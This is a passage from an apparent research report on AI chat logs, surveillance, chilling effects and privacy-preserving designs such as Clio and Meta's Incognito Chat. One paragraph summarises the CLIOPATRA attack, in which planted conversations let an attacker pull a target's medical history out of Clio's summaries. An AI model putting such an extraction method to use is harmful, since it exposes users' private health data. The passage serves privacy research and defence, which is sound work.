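National polls have better samples but ask vaguer questions. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew had changed the wording of the question. In the 2026 survey, 24% used a chatbot every day and 44% used ChatGPT. In April, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found a similar rate of daily use, 21%, but only 31% of its respondents never used AI, while 51% of Pew's did not use chatbots. YouGov asked about "AI tools", which covers more than chatbots.

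Pew also asked whether the increased use of AI would make people's personal information more or less secure. Of those surveyed, 71% expected it to become less secure and 3% more secure. The question does not separate hackers from advertisers, employers or the police, so we can't say how much of this worry concerns secondary use.

In both 2024 and 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Chatbot use grew by about half over the same period. Younger adults show the same pattern. Those under 30 were the most pessimistic about what AI will do to society, and adults under 50 were twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. Distrust evidently doesn't keep people in general away from chatbots, but Pew's summary doesn't show whether the new users were distrustful or whether distrustful users are more careful about what they type.

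*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a poll of 1,000 Americans who use AI for emotional or social purposes. Of these, 13% completely trusted that what they told AI was "private and confidential", another 18% trusted this quite a lot, and 22% did not trust it at all.

Trust rose steeply with use. Among people who talked to AI every day, 47% trusted its confidentiality completely or quite a lot, compared with 8% of those who did so a few times a year. The second group had only about 80 people, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the small sample. The pattern is equally consistent with distrust making people hold back and with people growing more trusting after months of using a chatbot without anything bad happening. The heaviest users may therefore have the most to lose if a new use of their conversations comes to light.

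*Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026), a policy brief based on a representative survey of 1,454 Canadians, reports that 79% were concerned about privacy violations by chatbots. But more than 70% were concerned about each major risk on the list, so the 79% figure is weak evidence of how much privacy matters to them compared with safety.

Many of the same people probably want companies to do more about safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). Monitoring is one way to prevent harm, but it requires records that could make personal information less secure. None of these polls asked people to choose between preventing harm and keeping personal information secure.

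### Polls on reporting users to the authorities

Two Canadian surveys asked directly about reporting within about two months of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Both found majorities in favour, but the wording of their questions matters a good deal. The Angus Reid Institute asked about a duty to report "user activity", which respondents could limit to illegal activity or extend to "potentially illegal" activity.

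Respondents probably had the shooting in mind, although neither answer mentions violence. Taken literally, the results would mean that more than three-quarters of Canadians want companies to report people who reveal that they cheat on their taxes or buy cocaine, which is far more reporting than OpenAI says it does. The poll is therefore good evidence that people support some duty to report, but it doesn't reliably show where they would set the limit.

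The other survey covered only violence. *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report* (El Shennawy, 2026) gives the question put to subscribers of The Logic: "Do you support the federal government requiring that chatbot companies report suspected violence?" Of those who answered, only 10% said no and 13% were unsure. The article describes the result as support for reporting "suspected imminent violence", but the question leaves out "imminent". OpenAI's old and new thresholds differ on almost exactly this point, so the answers can't show which threshold people prefer. The respondents were also self-selected readers of a business and technology publication, so they aren't typical Canadians.

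One respondent was "uneasy" about what companies would count as an imminent threat, and another doubted that the government could cope with the number of reports. Neither survey covered how many mistaken reports people would accept for each attacker identified, or whether they would change what they write if companies had to report threats. There seems to be no comparable national poll in the United States. YouGov's published questions do not cover reporting or the reuse of data.

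### Accountability capture

People who run record systems see what happens to the records afterwards, which users rarely do. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 of these people for *Accountability Capture*. The title is their term for how an organisation reshapes its work to keep records for accountability, including the unintended side effects. The idea comes from Philip Agre, who in 1993 described how companies reorganise work so that computers can track it.

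Agre divided this process into five stages. The accounts clerk's firm might go through them if it wanted to show an auditor who was responsible for every payment its agent made:

1. **Analysis.** The firm studies how it pays invoices and divides the work into units that a computer can record, such as a request, a tool call and an approval.
2. **Articulation.** It decides how these units may follow one another, which Agre calls a grammar of action. Every payment might need a request, then a check, then approval by a named person.
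3. **Imposition.** It makes staff work this way. The clerk used to settle small bills after a word with a colleague, and now has to press a button and type a reason.
4. **Instrumentation.** It installs the software that records each step, and staff begin to adapt to the recording.
5. **Elaboration.** It stores and analyses the records, merges them with others and adjusts the rules.

New uses are most likely to appear in the last stage, but the earlier stages make them easier. Once every payment has a named approver and a time, the firm can rank its clerks without collecting more data. The records may also be misleading because quick conversations with colleagues no longer appear anywhere, though these perhaps prevented more errors than the approval button does.

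Chappidi and colleagues use office attendance rules to illustrate how people adapt. When employers began counting badge swipes at the door, some employees swiped in, had a coffee and went home. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

### What the record-keepers reported

The team used Prolific, an online recruitment platform, to find people in 21 countries who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. Most had no more than five years' experience. They described software for hiring, purchasing, logistics and other tasks, and 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about the software.

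Respondents could choose several reasons for keeping records. The most common were monitoring or improving the system's performance (74%) and checking that it worked correctly (65%). But 47% said the records served "to monitor or improve staff performance", more than the 31% who mentioned legal and regulatory compliance.

This is the best available evidence that employers often use such records to judge their staff, but it is not evidence of function creep, because the team did not report whether monitoring staff had been a purpose from the start. For some of these systems, it may have been the main one. The answers also concern algorithmic systems in general and probably date from before most offices had AI agents. Still, if almost half of these organisations used other system records to monitor staff, some employers are probably doing the same with agents' tool-call logs, even though no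 cases have been documented.

Only 18% (18 respondents) agreed that potential data reuse was a concern, and at least 29 of the others reported that their organisations used records to monitor staff. Chappidi and colleagues think that organisations may not know enough to recognise the risk. That may be true, but some respondents may have trusted their access controls or regarded staff monitoring as an ordinary part of management. The survey went to people who build and run these systems, and the employees whose work appears in the records might well have answered differently.

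Twenty-three respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. If that is common, using records for appraisal makes them less reliable for oversight, because staff have a reason to falsify what an auditor will read. Employees can't edit a log that an AI provider holds, but they could easily use a personal account for the parts of a task they don't want recorded.

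However, some of the resistance had causes other than fear of appraisal. One respondent said that some staff avoided record-keeping because they were bad with computers. The team did not report whether evasion was more common where managers used the records to judge staff, the most important comparison here. Of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes positive, and one said that staff had become more careful with customers' details.

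### The missing before-and-after survey

None of these surveys measured whether learning of a new use of their records changes what people think or do. That would require questioning the same AI users before and after a company disclosed a new use, and no published survey appears to have done so. Kang and colleagues surveyed the same TraceTogether users twice but did not isolate the effect of the news about police access. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 2.5 million posts in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that concern about privacy rose after security incidents and some new features. However, people who post about an incident are those who care about it, and other users may not have noticed it.

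Asking people how they would react is a poor substitute for observing what they do. In Tran and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive and most doubted that theirs would stay private, but 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and about a quarter had used it for mental health support. They may have decided that the help was worth the risk, or not thought about the risk while typing.

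General attitudes to privacy don't reliably predict even people's answers about particular situations. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict how 1,000 people from five recent studies, including Tran and colleagues', had answered questions about sharing data. The models were given each person's stated attitudes to privacy, experience with chatbots and, where available, demographic details. The best model was right 40.4% of the time, and stated attitudes were often not the most useful information. The models may be partly at fault, but a company clearly can't use a poll showing that most people worry about privacy to work out how many of them would leave.

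Anthropic's decision in August 2025 to train on consumer chats was a good opportunity for a better study, because existing users had several weeks to choose whether to allow this. Researchers could have surveyed these users in September and again in November, asked permission to count their conversations, and compared them with users of a chatbot whose terms had not changed.

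## Studies of how people behave when they expect to be recorded

When people learn that someone is recording them, some avoid saying or looking up lawful things that they otherwise would. Researchers call this a chilling effect. The best-known evidence dates from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about its surveillance. They described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from nine companies, including Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. PRISM had been running for years, so people who changed their behaviour that month were reacting to the news, much as AI users might if they learned of a new use for old logs.

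### Google searches and Wikipedia visits after the leaks

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) collected weekly Google figures for 282 search terms in the United States and ten other countries throughout 2013. Some terms came from a list that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Others were embarrassing topics that volunteers had suggested, and the rest were the year's most popular searches. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated one term on measures including how likely it was to get them into trouble with the government or a friend.

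Google publishes an index from 0 to 100 instead of the number of searches, and the average in these data was about 13. After the leaks, the index for terms with an above-average risk of trouble with the government fell by about two points relative to other terms, and by more than three in the United States. Marthews and Tucker estimated the overall fall at roughly 10%. They found no such fall at the same time in 2012, which makes a seasonal pattern unlikely, and the result did not change when they controlled for the amount of news coverage.

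The size and geographic spread of the effect are less certain. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) discussed an earlier version of the research, in which the fall was small and appeared only in the United States. It called a press claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports a 5% fall that faded after a few months. In the 2015 version, however, the American estimate for the first five weeks was almost the same as for the rest of the year, so the effect showed little sign of fading by December, when the data end.

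Wikipedia publishes actual page views. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, added up the monthly views of 48 articles on topics from the terrorism part of the same government list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from January 2012 to August 2014. He used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × month + *β*₂ × after + *β*₃ × months since the event

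The variable "after" is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards. A chilling effect should make *β*₂, the immediate change, negative. If the effect lasts or grows, *β*₃, the change in slope, may be negative too.

| Articles | Immediate change | Later trend |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | Down by more than 30% | No significant change |
| The same without "Hamas" | Down by just under 25% | Growth turned into decline |
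| The 30 most privacy-sensitive | Down by about 26% | Growth turned into decline |
| Domestic security agencies, without two outliers | Down by 19%, or 7% after a statistical correction; neither significant | No significant change |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | Down by 2%, not significant | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | Down by 15% | No significant change |

Press reports such as Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* cited a drop of almost 30%. But traffic to all of English Wikipedia also fell that month, and after adjusting for this, Penney finds a drop of about 10%.

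Penney's evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving out one article. Views of "Hamas" soared during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014, and with that article included, the later trend did not change. Leaving it out is reasonable, and Penney reports both results, but the surges show how strongly news affects this traffic. The Boston Marathon bombing happened in April 2013, only two months before the leaks. If it sent unusual numbers of people to articles about terrorism, part of the drop in June was a return to normal, and a comparison with articles about bridges would not reveal this. Penney also fitted a separate model to each group of articles, which is weaker than testing directly whether views of the terrorism articles fell more than views of the others.

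Penney later wrote in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* that surveillance had affected "tens of millions of people, maybe more". His data measure page views, not people, and the 48 articles lost fewer than a million views a month even by the highest estimate.

Together, the two studies make it plausible that people temporarily make 5% to 10% fewer sensitive lookups when they expect to be recorded. The studies are not fully independent, because they cover the same event and use the same list of terms. Being monitored by the NSA is also more frightening than being monitored by most companies.

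A change that Google made in March 2012 is closer to function creep. Google began to combine the information it held about each user across its services, so that it could use a search for purposes beyond answering it. Over the next month or two, searches for sensitive topics such as bankruptcy and HIV fell by an estimated 3% to 7% compared with ordinary searches, with the largest fall in searches about health. Google had announced the change, and no government was involved, so a company's reuse of data may be enough to make some people more careful. But these are also index figures, and they can't show whether the same people later returned to their old habits.

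### Experiments with reminders of surveillance

Experimenters can randomly choose who is reminded of surveillance, so other events in the news don't distort the comparison. In January 2015, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff had 121 of 255 American participants read a notice that the NSA monitors citizens' online activities. She then showed all 255 an invented Facebook post about air strikes against Islamic State and asked how likely they were to comment on it, like it, share it or write their own post.

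The notice alone made no significant difference to how willing people were to speak. It reduced willingness only among people who thought surveillance was justified and believed that most Americans disagreed with them. This result is fragile because it depends on a small part of a small sample, and participants only predicted what they would do. If it is right, people can accept monitoring and still censor themselves, so a company could win its users' approval for safety logs without getting them to speak openly.

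Later results are mixed. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) lists several. In an experiment with 540 Americans, published in 2023, Stoycheff found that a website notice about surveillance had a chilling effect but one about content moderation did not. Stubenvoll and Binder taught 500 mostly female Austrian students about data collection and saw no significant effect on their behaviour. Mak and colleagues surveyed 504 people in Hong Kong about a new national security law and found no direct effect on what they expressed. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, but they protected their privacy more and became more politically active. None of these studies closely repeated the 2015 experiment, so they don't refute it, but they do suggest that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

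In the most thorough experiment so far, Festic and colleagues followed 827 Swiss internet users for six weeks in 2023. At each of 19 prompts, they randomly varied participants' exposure to descriptions of how organisations collect and analyse people's data. When participants saw more of these descriptions than usual, they felt less comfortable searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details. But participants who saw more of them in total were not reliably less comfortable than those who saw fewer.

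The discomfort may pass quickly, or the random draws may have given most people similar totals, which would leave little difference to detect. Either way, the outcome was how comfortable people felt, and someone can feel uneasy and still type the question.

It is also unclear who reacts most. For *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney asked people how they would respond to hypothetical scenarios. In his Slate article *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017), he reports that women, younger people and those who knew more about the NSA stories expected to hold back more. In the Swiss experiment, women and older people were less comfortable overall, but no group reacted more strongly than another to the accounts.

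*The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a 2017 chapter by Tucker and Marthews, suggested that lawmakers could stop asking whether surveillance has a chilling effect and ask what to do about it. That was a fair response to courts that had dismissed such effects as speculation. For AI logs, though, the size of the effect matters as much as its existence, and these experiments don't establish how large it is.

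### Whether the purpose of monitoring matters at work

Employees usually know who is monitoring them and what that person can do to them. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 70 samples. The correlations were small. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, monitoring had correlations of −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress, −0.01 with performance and 0.09 with behaviour that harms the employer, such as breaking rules. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress between employees.

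These averages combine many kinds of monitoring. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) covered 94 samples with 23,461 people and also found no improvement in performance. Monitoring was associated with more stress whatever form it took, but employees had better attitudes when employers monitored openly and less intrusively.

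The effect of purpose is harder to isolate. Wells, Moorman and Werner (2007) found in *The impact of the perceived purpose of electronic performance monitoring on an array of attitudinal variables* that employees who thought their employer monitored them to help them develop, rather than to deter misconduct, considered the monitoring fairer. But people who already like their employer may assume better motives.

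Schlund and Zitek (2024) varied the stated purpose of monitoring in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*. In the last of their four experiments, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They felt less autonomy and were more inclined to resist when an algorithm monitored them than when a person did. Both reactions were weaker when the algorithm's stated purpose was to help staff improve rather than to evaluate them.

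This is fairly good evidence that purpose affects how people react, at least in an imagined job. It contrasts with Tran and colleagues' survey, in which purpose hardly mattered. The call-centre participants considered only one situation, and the person receiving the data had power over them, which may explain the difference. Neither study tested a change of purpose. An employer that promised coaching and later used the records to dismiss people might provoke a much stronger reaction than one that had announced discipline from the start. Helping staff improve is also a different aim from safety, and a safety log may well lead to punishment.

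### A speech-aid user who logged his own conversations

No published experiment seems to have varied logging, human review or police referral in an AI chat and then measured what people type. The closest account covers one person, Tobias Weinberg, a Cornell Tech researcher who has a speech impairment and talks to people by typing on his phone and showing them the screen. For *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026), he used an app that stored everything he typed in face-to-face conversations from November 2024 to May 2025, 19,764 messages in all. The team then trained a language model on the messages to suggest words in his style.

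Within two weeks, Weinberg noticed that he was avoiding swear words, dark jokes and gossip with the doorman. He describes this as automatic. Sometimes he was thinking about the future model: "I don't want the LLM to learn this from me." Once, the record itself bothered him. He wanted to complain to a friend about a neighbour he was in a dispute with, so he went back to his old notes app, which the project did not log.

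Weinberg held back even though he had designed the app, he chose what went into the training data, and no employer or police officer was going to read it. Users of a commercial chatbot have much less control over their logs. In the neighbour episode, he also clearly moved a sensitive topic elsewhere. The episode doesn't appear in the log, and readers know about it only because he kept a diary.

One case can't show how common self-censorship is. Weinberg was studying his own reactions and knew that he would publish them, which may have made him notice self-censorship or caused some of it. Nobody had recorded how he talked before the project, so he could not measure how much he had changed. He didn't become entirely guarded, since a filter for offensive language later removed 269 messages. His typing replaces speech, which normally leaves no record, whereas chatbot users already expect to write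 things down. Weinberg and colleagues do not claim that his experience applies to other users of speech aids.

### Rising use and topics that move elsewhere

One objection is that chatbot use has kept growing despite news of court orders, police referrals and training on people's chats. If people cared much about their conversations being reused, one might expect growth to have at least paused.

The growth suggests that reuse isn't driving large numbers of people away, but it is weak evidence about what they type. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a week, of which 2% are sensitive. A year later it has 150 million, but only 1% are sensitive. Total use has risen by 50%, while sensitive conversations have fallen from 2 million to 1.5 million. The Google data had this pattern on a smaller scale. As StatsChat pointed out, total search volume kept growing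 while sensitive searches declined slightly.

People can also take sensitive topics elsewhere without visibly changing total traffic. At the end of 2013, DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic. Even that could account for a 10% fall in sensitive Google searches. If one Google search in 1,000 was sensitive, the fall would be one search in 10,000, or a fortieth of DuckDuckGo's traffic. Strategic Study India (2016) cites a Pew survey in which 14% of Americans who had heard of the Snowden stories said they were talking more in person instead of by phone.

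The claim that lost trust drives sensitive conversations elsewhere could fit either a rise or a fall in use. Critics can blame lost trust if use falls, and can still say that the sensitive topics have moved if it rises. To support the claim, researchers would first need to show that sensitive conversations fell among the same users, because new users who mostly want help with homework would lower the sensitive share even if nobody had become more careful. They would also have to find the missing conversations on another service or learn from users that they had stopped having them.

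Increased use of a more private service does not by itself show that people are avoiding surveillance. Marthews and Tucker note that daily users of Tor, software that hides who is visiting a website, rose from under 1 million to over 5 million in the summer and autumn of 2013. Much of the increase came from a botnet, a network of infected computers.

AI providers could check their records to see whether the same users have fewer sensitive conversations over time, though they would have to analyse private conversations to do it.

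### The missing experiment

The experiment that would help most would change what users are told about later uses of their conversations while keeping the monitoring itself the same. Every participant would use the same chatbot, with the same automated checks, reviewers and retention period. For the first four weeks they would all have the same terms. Each would then receive one of four notices, chosen at random:

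| Group | What the notice adds |
|---|---|
| Reminder only | Nothing. It repeats that staff and software check conversations for misuse |
| Limited use | A promise to use the records for nothing else, except in an emergency |
| Police | Staff may report threats of violence to the police |
| Training | The company will also train its commercial models on the conversations |

The first group is essential because the Swiss experiment suggests that any mention of data collection can make people uneasy. Comparing each other group with the first would separate the effect of the new use from that of the reminder.

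The team would need to measure disclosure, switching and acceptance over the next two months. To measure disclosure, the team could use software on each participant's device that counts personal details about health, money or relationships and sends the researchers only the totals, so that the measurement does not create another log. To measure switching, the team could offer participants a second, slightly less capable chatbot that keeps no records. If participants used it mainly for sensitive topics, that would be direct evidence of displacement. To measure acceptance, the team could ask participants whether the monitoring is justified, then offer them a small payment to continue with it. Stoycheff's result is a reason not to use any of these measures in place of another.

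The notices would have to be true. The company could train a model on one group's conversations and leave the others out. Police reporting is harder, because the team could not ignore a participant's credible plan to kill someone just because the participant was in a different group. The consent form would have to tell everyone about emergency reporting, and only the police group would be reminded of it in the chat. This would probably make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

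The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose 20% of users normally disclose something sensitive during the study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18%, a relative drop about the size of the Google effect, the team would need roughly 6,000 people in each group, or 24,000 in all. Detecting a fall to 15% would require only about 900 per group. Using data from the first four weeks would reduce these numbers somewhat, but a university laboratory would still struggle to recruit enough people, while a large AI company could do it easily.

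Even then, the results would describe ordinary users, not the rare attackers whose departure would reduce detections.

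## Designs that limit how safety logs can be reused

A company can limit how it uses its safety logs without first measuring how users would react. It can delete the logs sooner, restrict who reads them, study them only in aggregate, or process conversations in hardware its own staff can't see into. Each design blocks only some uses, and the strongest also blocks much of the monitoring.

### Deletion, separation and access

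Deleting logs on a schedule limits how much can be reused. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days holds about 30 days of traffic at any time, so that is the most a hacker or a new owner can get. If it kept everything for two years, it would hold about 24 times as much. However, scheduled deletion does not restrict how the company uses the logs before deleting them, and 30 days is long enough to train a model on a conversation.

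Some investigations take longer than 30 days, so the company needs exceptions, which should also expire. It might keep a flagged conversation only while a case is open, and require someone to renew the case every 90 days with a written reason. Anthropic keeps its safety scores for up to seven years. Christakis explains that one purpose is to see whether a classifier has begun to flag more or fewer conversations. Monthly totals would probably serve that purpose without leaving a seven-year record that a particular conversation was flagged.

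A company can also keep safety copies and product data in separate databases, with different keys and different staff. A team that builds a training set from the product database then can't include flagged conversations just because they are at hand. But the company can still merge the databases, and a court can order it to preserve both. Christakis wants a similar separation in users' settings, so that people can turn off training and still keep their full chat history.

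Christakis recommends "just-in-time" access to the safety database, under which nobody has standing permission to read conversations. A reviewer requests a particular conversation, selects a purpose from a fixed list, and gets access that soon expires. This stops casual browsing and shuts out teams whose purpose is not on the list. But it relies on reviewers to give honest and specific reasons, and some police officers who searched Flock's licence-plate records did not give them. Software could provide a stronger check by requiring a case number and confirming that the case concerns the account whose conversation was requested.

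To catch false declarations, the company can record each reading in an access log that nobody can quietly edit. One common method is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string. The software computes the string for each entry, *e*ₙ, from the entry itself and the previous string:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

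A hash chain stores each log entry with a string computed from that entry and the previous string. If an administrator deletes entry 500, which shows that a manager read an employee's transcript, the strings from that point on no longer match the entries. The administrator could recompute all of them, so the company should regularly send the latest string to an outside auditor, whose copy would expose the change. A hash chain makes the reading traceable only if somebody checks, and it doesn't prevent reuse or show what a reader did with the text afterwards.

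A company can give another organisation a veto over the reuse of its safety logs by splitting the encryption key between them. The company encrypts a stored transcript with a key, *K*, and generates a random string, *R*, of the same length. It gives *R* to the other organisation and keeps only *K* XOR *R*, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 wherever they match. Either piece alone looks random, but anyone with both can recover the key. The company then can't train on the stored transcripts or sell them in readable form unless the other organisation provides its piece.

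However, the company has to read a conversation to answer and scan it, so a split key protects only the stored copy, and only if no other copy exists. The veto also does little if neither key holder has a reason to use it, as the Luca case showed.

### Clio and analysis in bulk

Many secondary uses don't require anyone to read individual conversations. A product team may only want to know what people use a model for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to answer such questions in five stages:

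1. A model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as its topic, leaving out private information.
2. Software groups conversations with similar topics.
3. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another check removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
4. The system sorts the groups into broader categories.
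5. Analysts explore the categories on a map or in a list.

An analyst using Clio might see a group of people who wanted help writing a dark comedy, but not their scripts. The team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. The team also examined a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the groups that analysts would see.

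The privacy result is encouraging, but the sample is small for a system that handles millions of conversations. Even if each conversation counted as an independent test, finding no leaks in 5,000 would be compatible with a true rate of 600 leaks per million conversations.

For safety work, Anthropic turns some of these protections off. It keeps small groups, skips the final privacy check and can trace results back to accounts, which it must do to ban them. Only a few authorised staff may see these results. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated spam accounts. Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find groups of conversations that the safety classifiers had wrongly flagged, including requests for CV advice and discussions of monsters' combat statistics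 in Dungeons & Dragons.

A few settings determine whether bulk analysis can hide individuals or identify them. An employer with a similar tool could switch from studying what a department uses an agent for to identifying the employees in its smallest group. The main protection would be control over who may change the settings. Bulk analysis also can't replace ordinary scanning, because a lone attacker's conversation may not resemble enough others to form a pattern.

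Clio's protections can also fail when they are all on. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio using artificial medical conversations. An attacker who could add conversations to the data and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom could extract the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no false results. Fewer conversations were vulnerable in larger datasets. The model that checks summaries for private information missed major leaks.

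Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the team that it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it presented a pilot that had given outside researchers access to Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Independent testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the tests did not cover the case in which an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, plants conversations in the data.

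The pilot is a new use of the tool, and it is valuable if it lets people outside Anthropic study how AI affects society. It hardly counts as function creep, because Anthropic announced it. But wider access makes the attack more plausible, and the attack shows that checks by several models don't guarantee that Clio's summaries are anonymous.

### Processing that the provider can't see

On 13 May 2026, Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reported a design that goes much further. In this mode, people can talk to Meta's AI assistant without Meta being able to read the conversation. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, explain how it works:

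1. The user's phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay knows who the user is but can't read the request. Meta receives the encrypted request but not the user's identity.
2. Before it sends any content, the phone asks the server's hardware for a signed statement of which code is running. If the code doesn't match a version that Meta has publicly logged, the phone sends nothing.
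3. The phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that it shares only with a sealed part of the server, called a trusted execution environment. The hardware hides what happens there from the server's own operating system and from Meta's administrators.
4. The model answers inside the sealed environment, which sends back an encrypted reply and then erases the conversation from memory without writing it to disk.

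Because Meta has no readable text, it can't use conversations for training or staff review, and it can disclose almost nothing to police or opposing lawyers. Meta's documents don't mention advertising, but Christakis and Swire reason that Meta can't target advertisements using words it can't read. Meta still knows that somebody made a request, and it receives the text if a user chooses to report a message. The police could also read a conversation still open on a phone they have seized.

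Users have to trust the chip makers (AMD and Nvidia), the code inside the sealed environment, and Fastly, which could identify users if it worked with Meta. Researchers have broken into similar hardware. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system, and Meta fixed the eight severe ones before release. Another firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days reviewing an earlier feature that summarises messages using the same technology, and confirmed from the source code that it keeps no data. These audits are better evidence than a privacy policy, but few users could check the findings themselves.

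Meta can also withdraw the protection. On 8 May, five days before the announcement, it removed optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's private messages. The company said few people had used it, while some observers suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups. A technical limit therefore doesn't necessarily last longer than a written promise. But if Meta abandons Incognito Chat, it can't recover conversations it never stored, whereas a company that changes its privacy policy may be able to reuse the ones it kept.

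Christakis had proposed something similar in March 2026 under the name Sealed Mode. The provider would encrypt conversations in this mode strongly, delete them quickly, and not use them for training or advertising. Staff would read them only in exceptional cases. The mode could store a user's medicines and allergies, but the provider could not use that profile anywhere else. Incognito Chat keeps nothing from one session to the next, which is safer but much less useful to someone managing an illness.

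Sealed Mode would also allow narrow automated checks, and staff could open a conversation after a serious trigger, such as an imminent threat of self-harm. These exceptions preserve some ability to detect harm, but they make the protection depend on the list of triggers, which could grow gradually, as OpenAI's criteria for police referrals did. Christakis would therefore require the provider to document each exception and let someone audit it. He leaves open whether oversight should come from the provider's own declarations, a technical standard or official certification.

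### What a sealed system can't detect

Meta can still run safety checks inside the sealed environment without seeing the requests or the refusals. The model refuses some requests, and separate classifiers can block a harmful prompt or answer. The assistant can direct a suicidal user to help, and it temporarily blocks people who keep trying to get around the rules.

These checks can stop a chatbot from helping a user build a bomb, but nobody at the company knows enough to alert the police or warn the person the user plans to kill.

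Attacks that spread over many requests are also harder to catch, since each new session starts with no record of earlier ones. The provider also learns little about its own mistakes. Anthropic found its misfiring classifiers by examining conversations, whereas Meta will learn of a wrongful refusal by Incognito Chat only if the user reports it.

A company may have reasons besides privacy for accepting these losses. Christakis and Swire point out that lawsuits over chatbot harm often depend on what the provider knew, and that the provider of a sealed system knows much less. Plaintiffs could still argue that it should have known of the danger, and scrutiny would then have to focus on how the company designs its classifiers and refusals. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* also raises the question of who can scrutinise a system when even its maker can't see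 what users asked.

One compromise would be to program the sealed environment to release a conversation if a classifier found a specific threat to kill someone. The hardware's signed statement would let outsiders see if the release code had changed, an advantage over an ordinary policy. But no one could review the conversation before its release, so every false alarm would expose an innocent user. Outsiders would also struggle to tell from a new classifier's millions of numbers whether it had begun to flag people planning a protest. Releasing only daily totals of refusals by category would be much safer. These could show a rise in requests about weapons, but not who made them.

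Swire and two colleagues argue that the police have less to fear from encryption than they claim, because they can get location records, cloud backups and much else. This argument is good when investigators already have a suspect, but weaker for referrals, because a conversation may be the first reason anyone has to look at a person.

A sealed mode limited to health questions would let fewer threats go undetected than one that covers every subject. If a company offers a sealed mode for every subject alongside its ordinary chatbot, dangerous users can avoid monitoring without changing apps. Incognito Chat covers every subject, and nobody has published an estimate of how many threats go undetected because of it.

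### Different views of an agent's actions

Sealed logs are better suited to private conversations than to agents that change other people's files, because those people may need to find out what happened. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents and related safeguards, 46 of them research papers. Thirty-seven clearly showed that the system kept traces of what an agent did. Only six clearly described a check before a consequential action, two a way to repair the damage, and one a way to challenge an action. That last document concerned AI systems in general rather than a working agent.

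These counts cover only what the documents disclose, and the systems may have undocumented safeguards. One person did the coding, and the pair chose documents for their technical detail. Complaints are also largely irrelevant to a research paper on how well an agent writes code. Still, the gap between 37 and one suggests that developers have put far more thought into recording actions than into who can use the records to get a mistake corrected.

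More logging would not necessarily help, since only nine documents clearly addressed privacy or surveillance. Shi and DiFranzo instead suggest giving each group a limited view of the same record:

| Reader | What the view contains |
|---|---|
| Developer | The detailed sequence of steps and errors |
| Auditor | Permissions, the versions of the policy and model in force, checks and overrides |
| User | The important steps and what the user can still change |
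| Other affected person | The action that involved them, its claimed justification, who is responsible and how to get it corrected |

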